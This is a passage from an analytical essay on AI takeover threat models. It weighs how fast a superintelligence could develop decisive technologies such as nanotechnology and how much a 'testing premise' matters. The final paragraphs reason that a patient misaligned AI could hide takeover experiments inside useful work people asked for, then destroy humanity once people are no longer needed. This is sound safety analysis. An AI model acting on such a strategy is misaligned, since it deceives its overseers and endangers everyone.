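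Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have made little effort to estimate how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve that quickly once it does all AI research, but thinks nobody knows whether enough brilliant workers could then develop nanotechnology so soon.

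Epoch AI suggests choosing a specific technology, stating how many AIs there are and what equipment they can use, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. For example, an analyst could start with a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the analysis would at least show which abilities a superintelligence would need in order to do better. Epoch AI knows of only one published analysis of this kind, Binder's estimate of how fast robots could expand solar power.

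A theoretical analysis can show that a technology is possible without showing that it would work the first time. Epoch AI mentions that the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Forty-one years later, a German V-2 became the first rocket to reach space. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, but the V-2's early test launches in 1942 still failed, even though its engineers had a large state budget. A superintelligence would presumably have needed fewer failures, but nobody has estimated how many fewer.

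### The testing premise

The low-capital argument depends mostly on the testing premise. The manufacturing premise is fairly plausible for a small number of orders, since contractors already make things to other people's designs. But if the first design fails, the AI has to find out what went wrong, perhaps hire people to help, and order again. The design premise is also weaker without the testing premise. A superintelligence might still be able to develop a decisive technology, but it would need a research program instead of a single act of design, and research programs usually take equipment and time.

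Yudkowsky's case for the difficulty of alignment shows why the testing premise needs strong support. In the same 2022 essay, he argues that people will have to align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the "first critical try", and that this is much harder than ordinary science, where researchers can fail and start again. The nanotechnology scenario requires the AI to do something comparable with its machines. The two claims are compatible, because the AI is supposed to be far more intelligent than people and might be able to repeat a failed order quietly, whereas people could not recover from a fatal mistake. But anyone who believes both claims needs a reason to think that intelligence would remove most of the difficulty of first attempts.

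If the testing premise is false, a misaligned AI could still take over, but it would have to run experiments first. This would give people more time and more evidence, which would help them only if they could recognize the experiments as part of a takeover attempt. One of Sokolsky's commenters expects secrecy to slow an AI's research a good deal, but expects research to go much faster than it does now if people cooperate with the AI. A patient AI would therefore have good reason to experiment openly, as part of useful work that people had asked for.

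Sokolsky predicts that an AI will spend at least 30 years persuading people to let it run their supply chains and conduct complex experiments, then destroy humanity once it no longer needs people. If AI made such a program ten times faster, as Amodei expects it to do for biology, the 30 years would become three. People would probably see most of the laboratories and factories being built in that time, and might welcome them.
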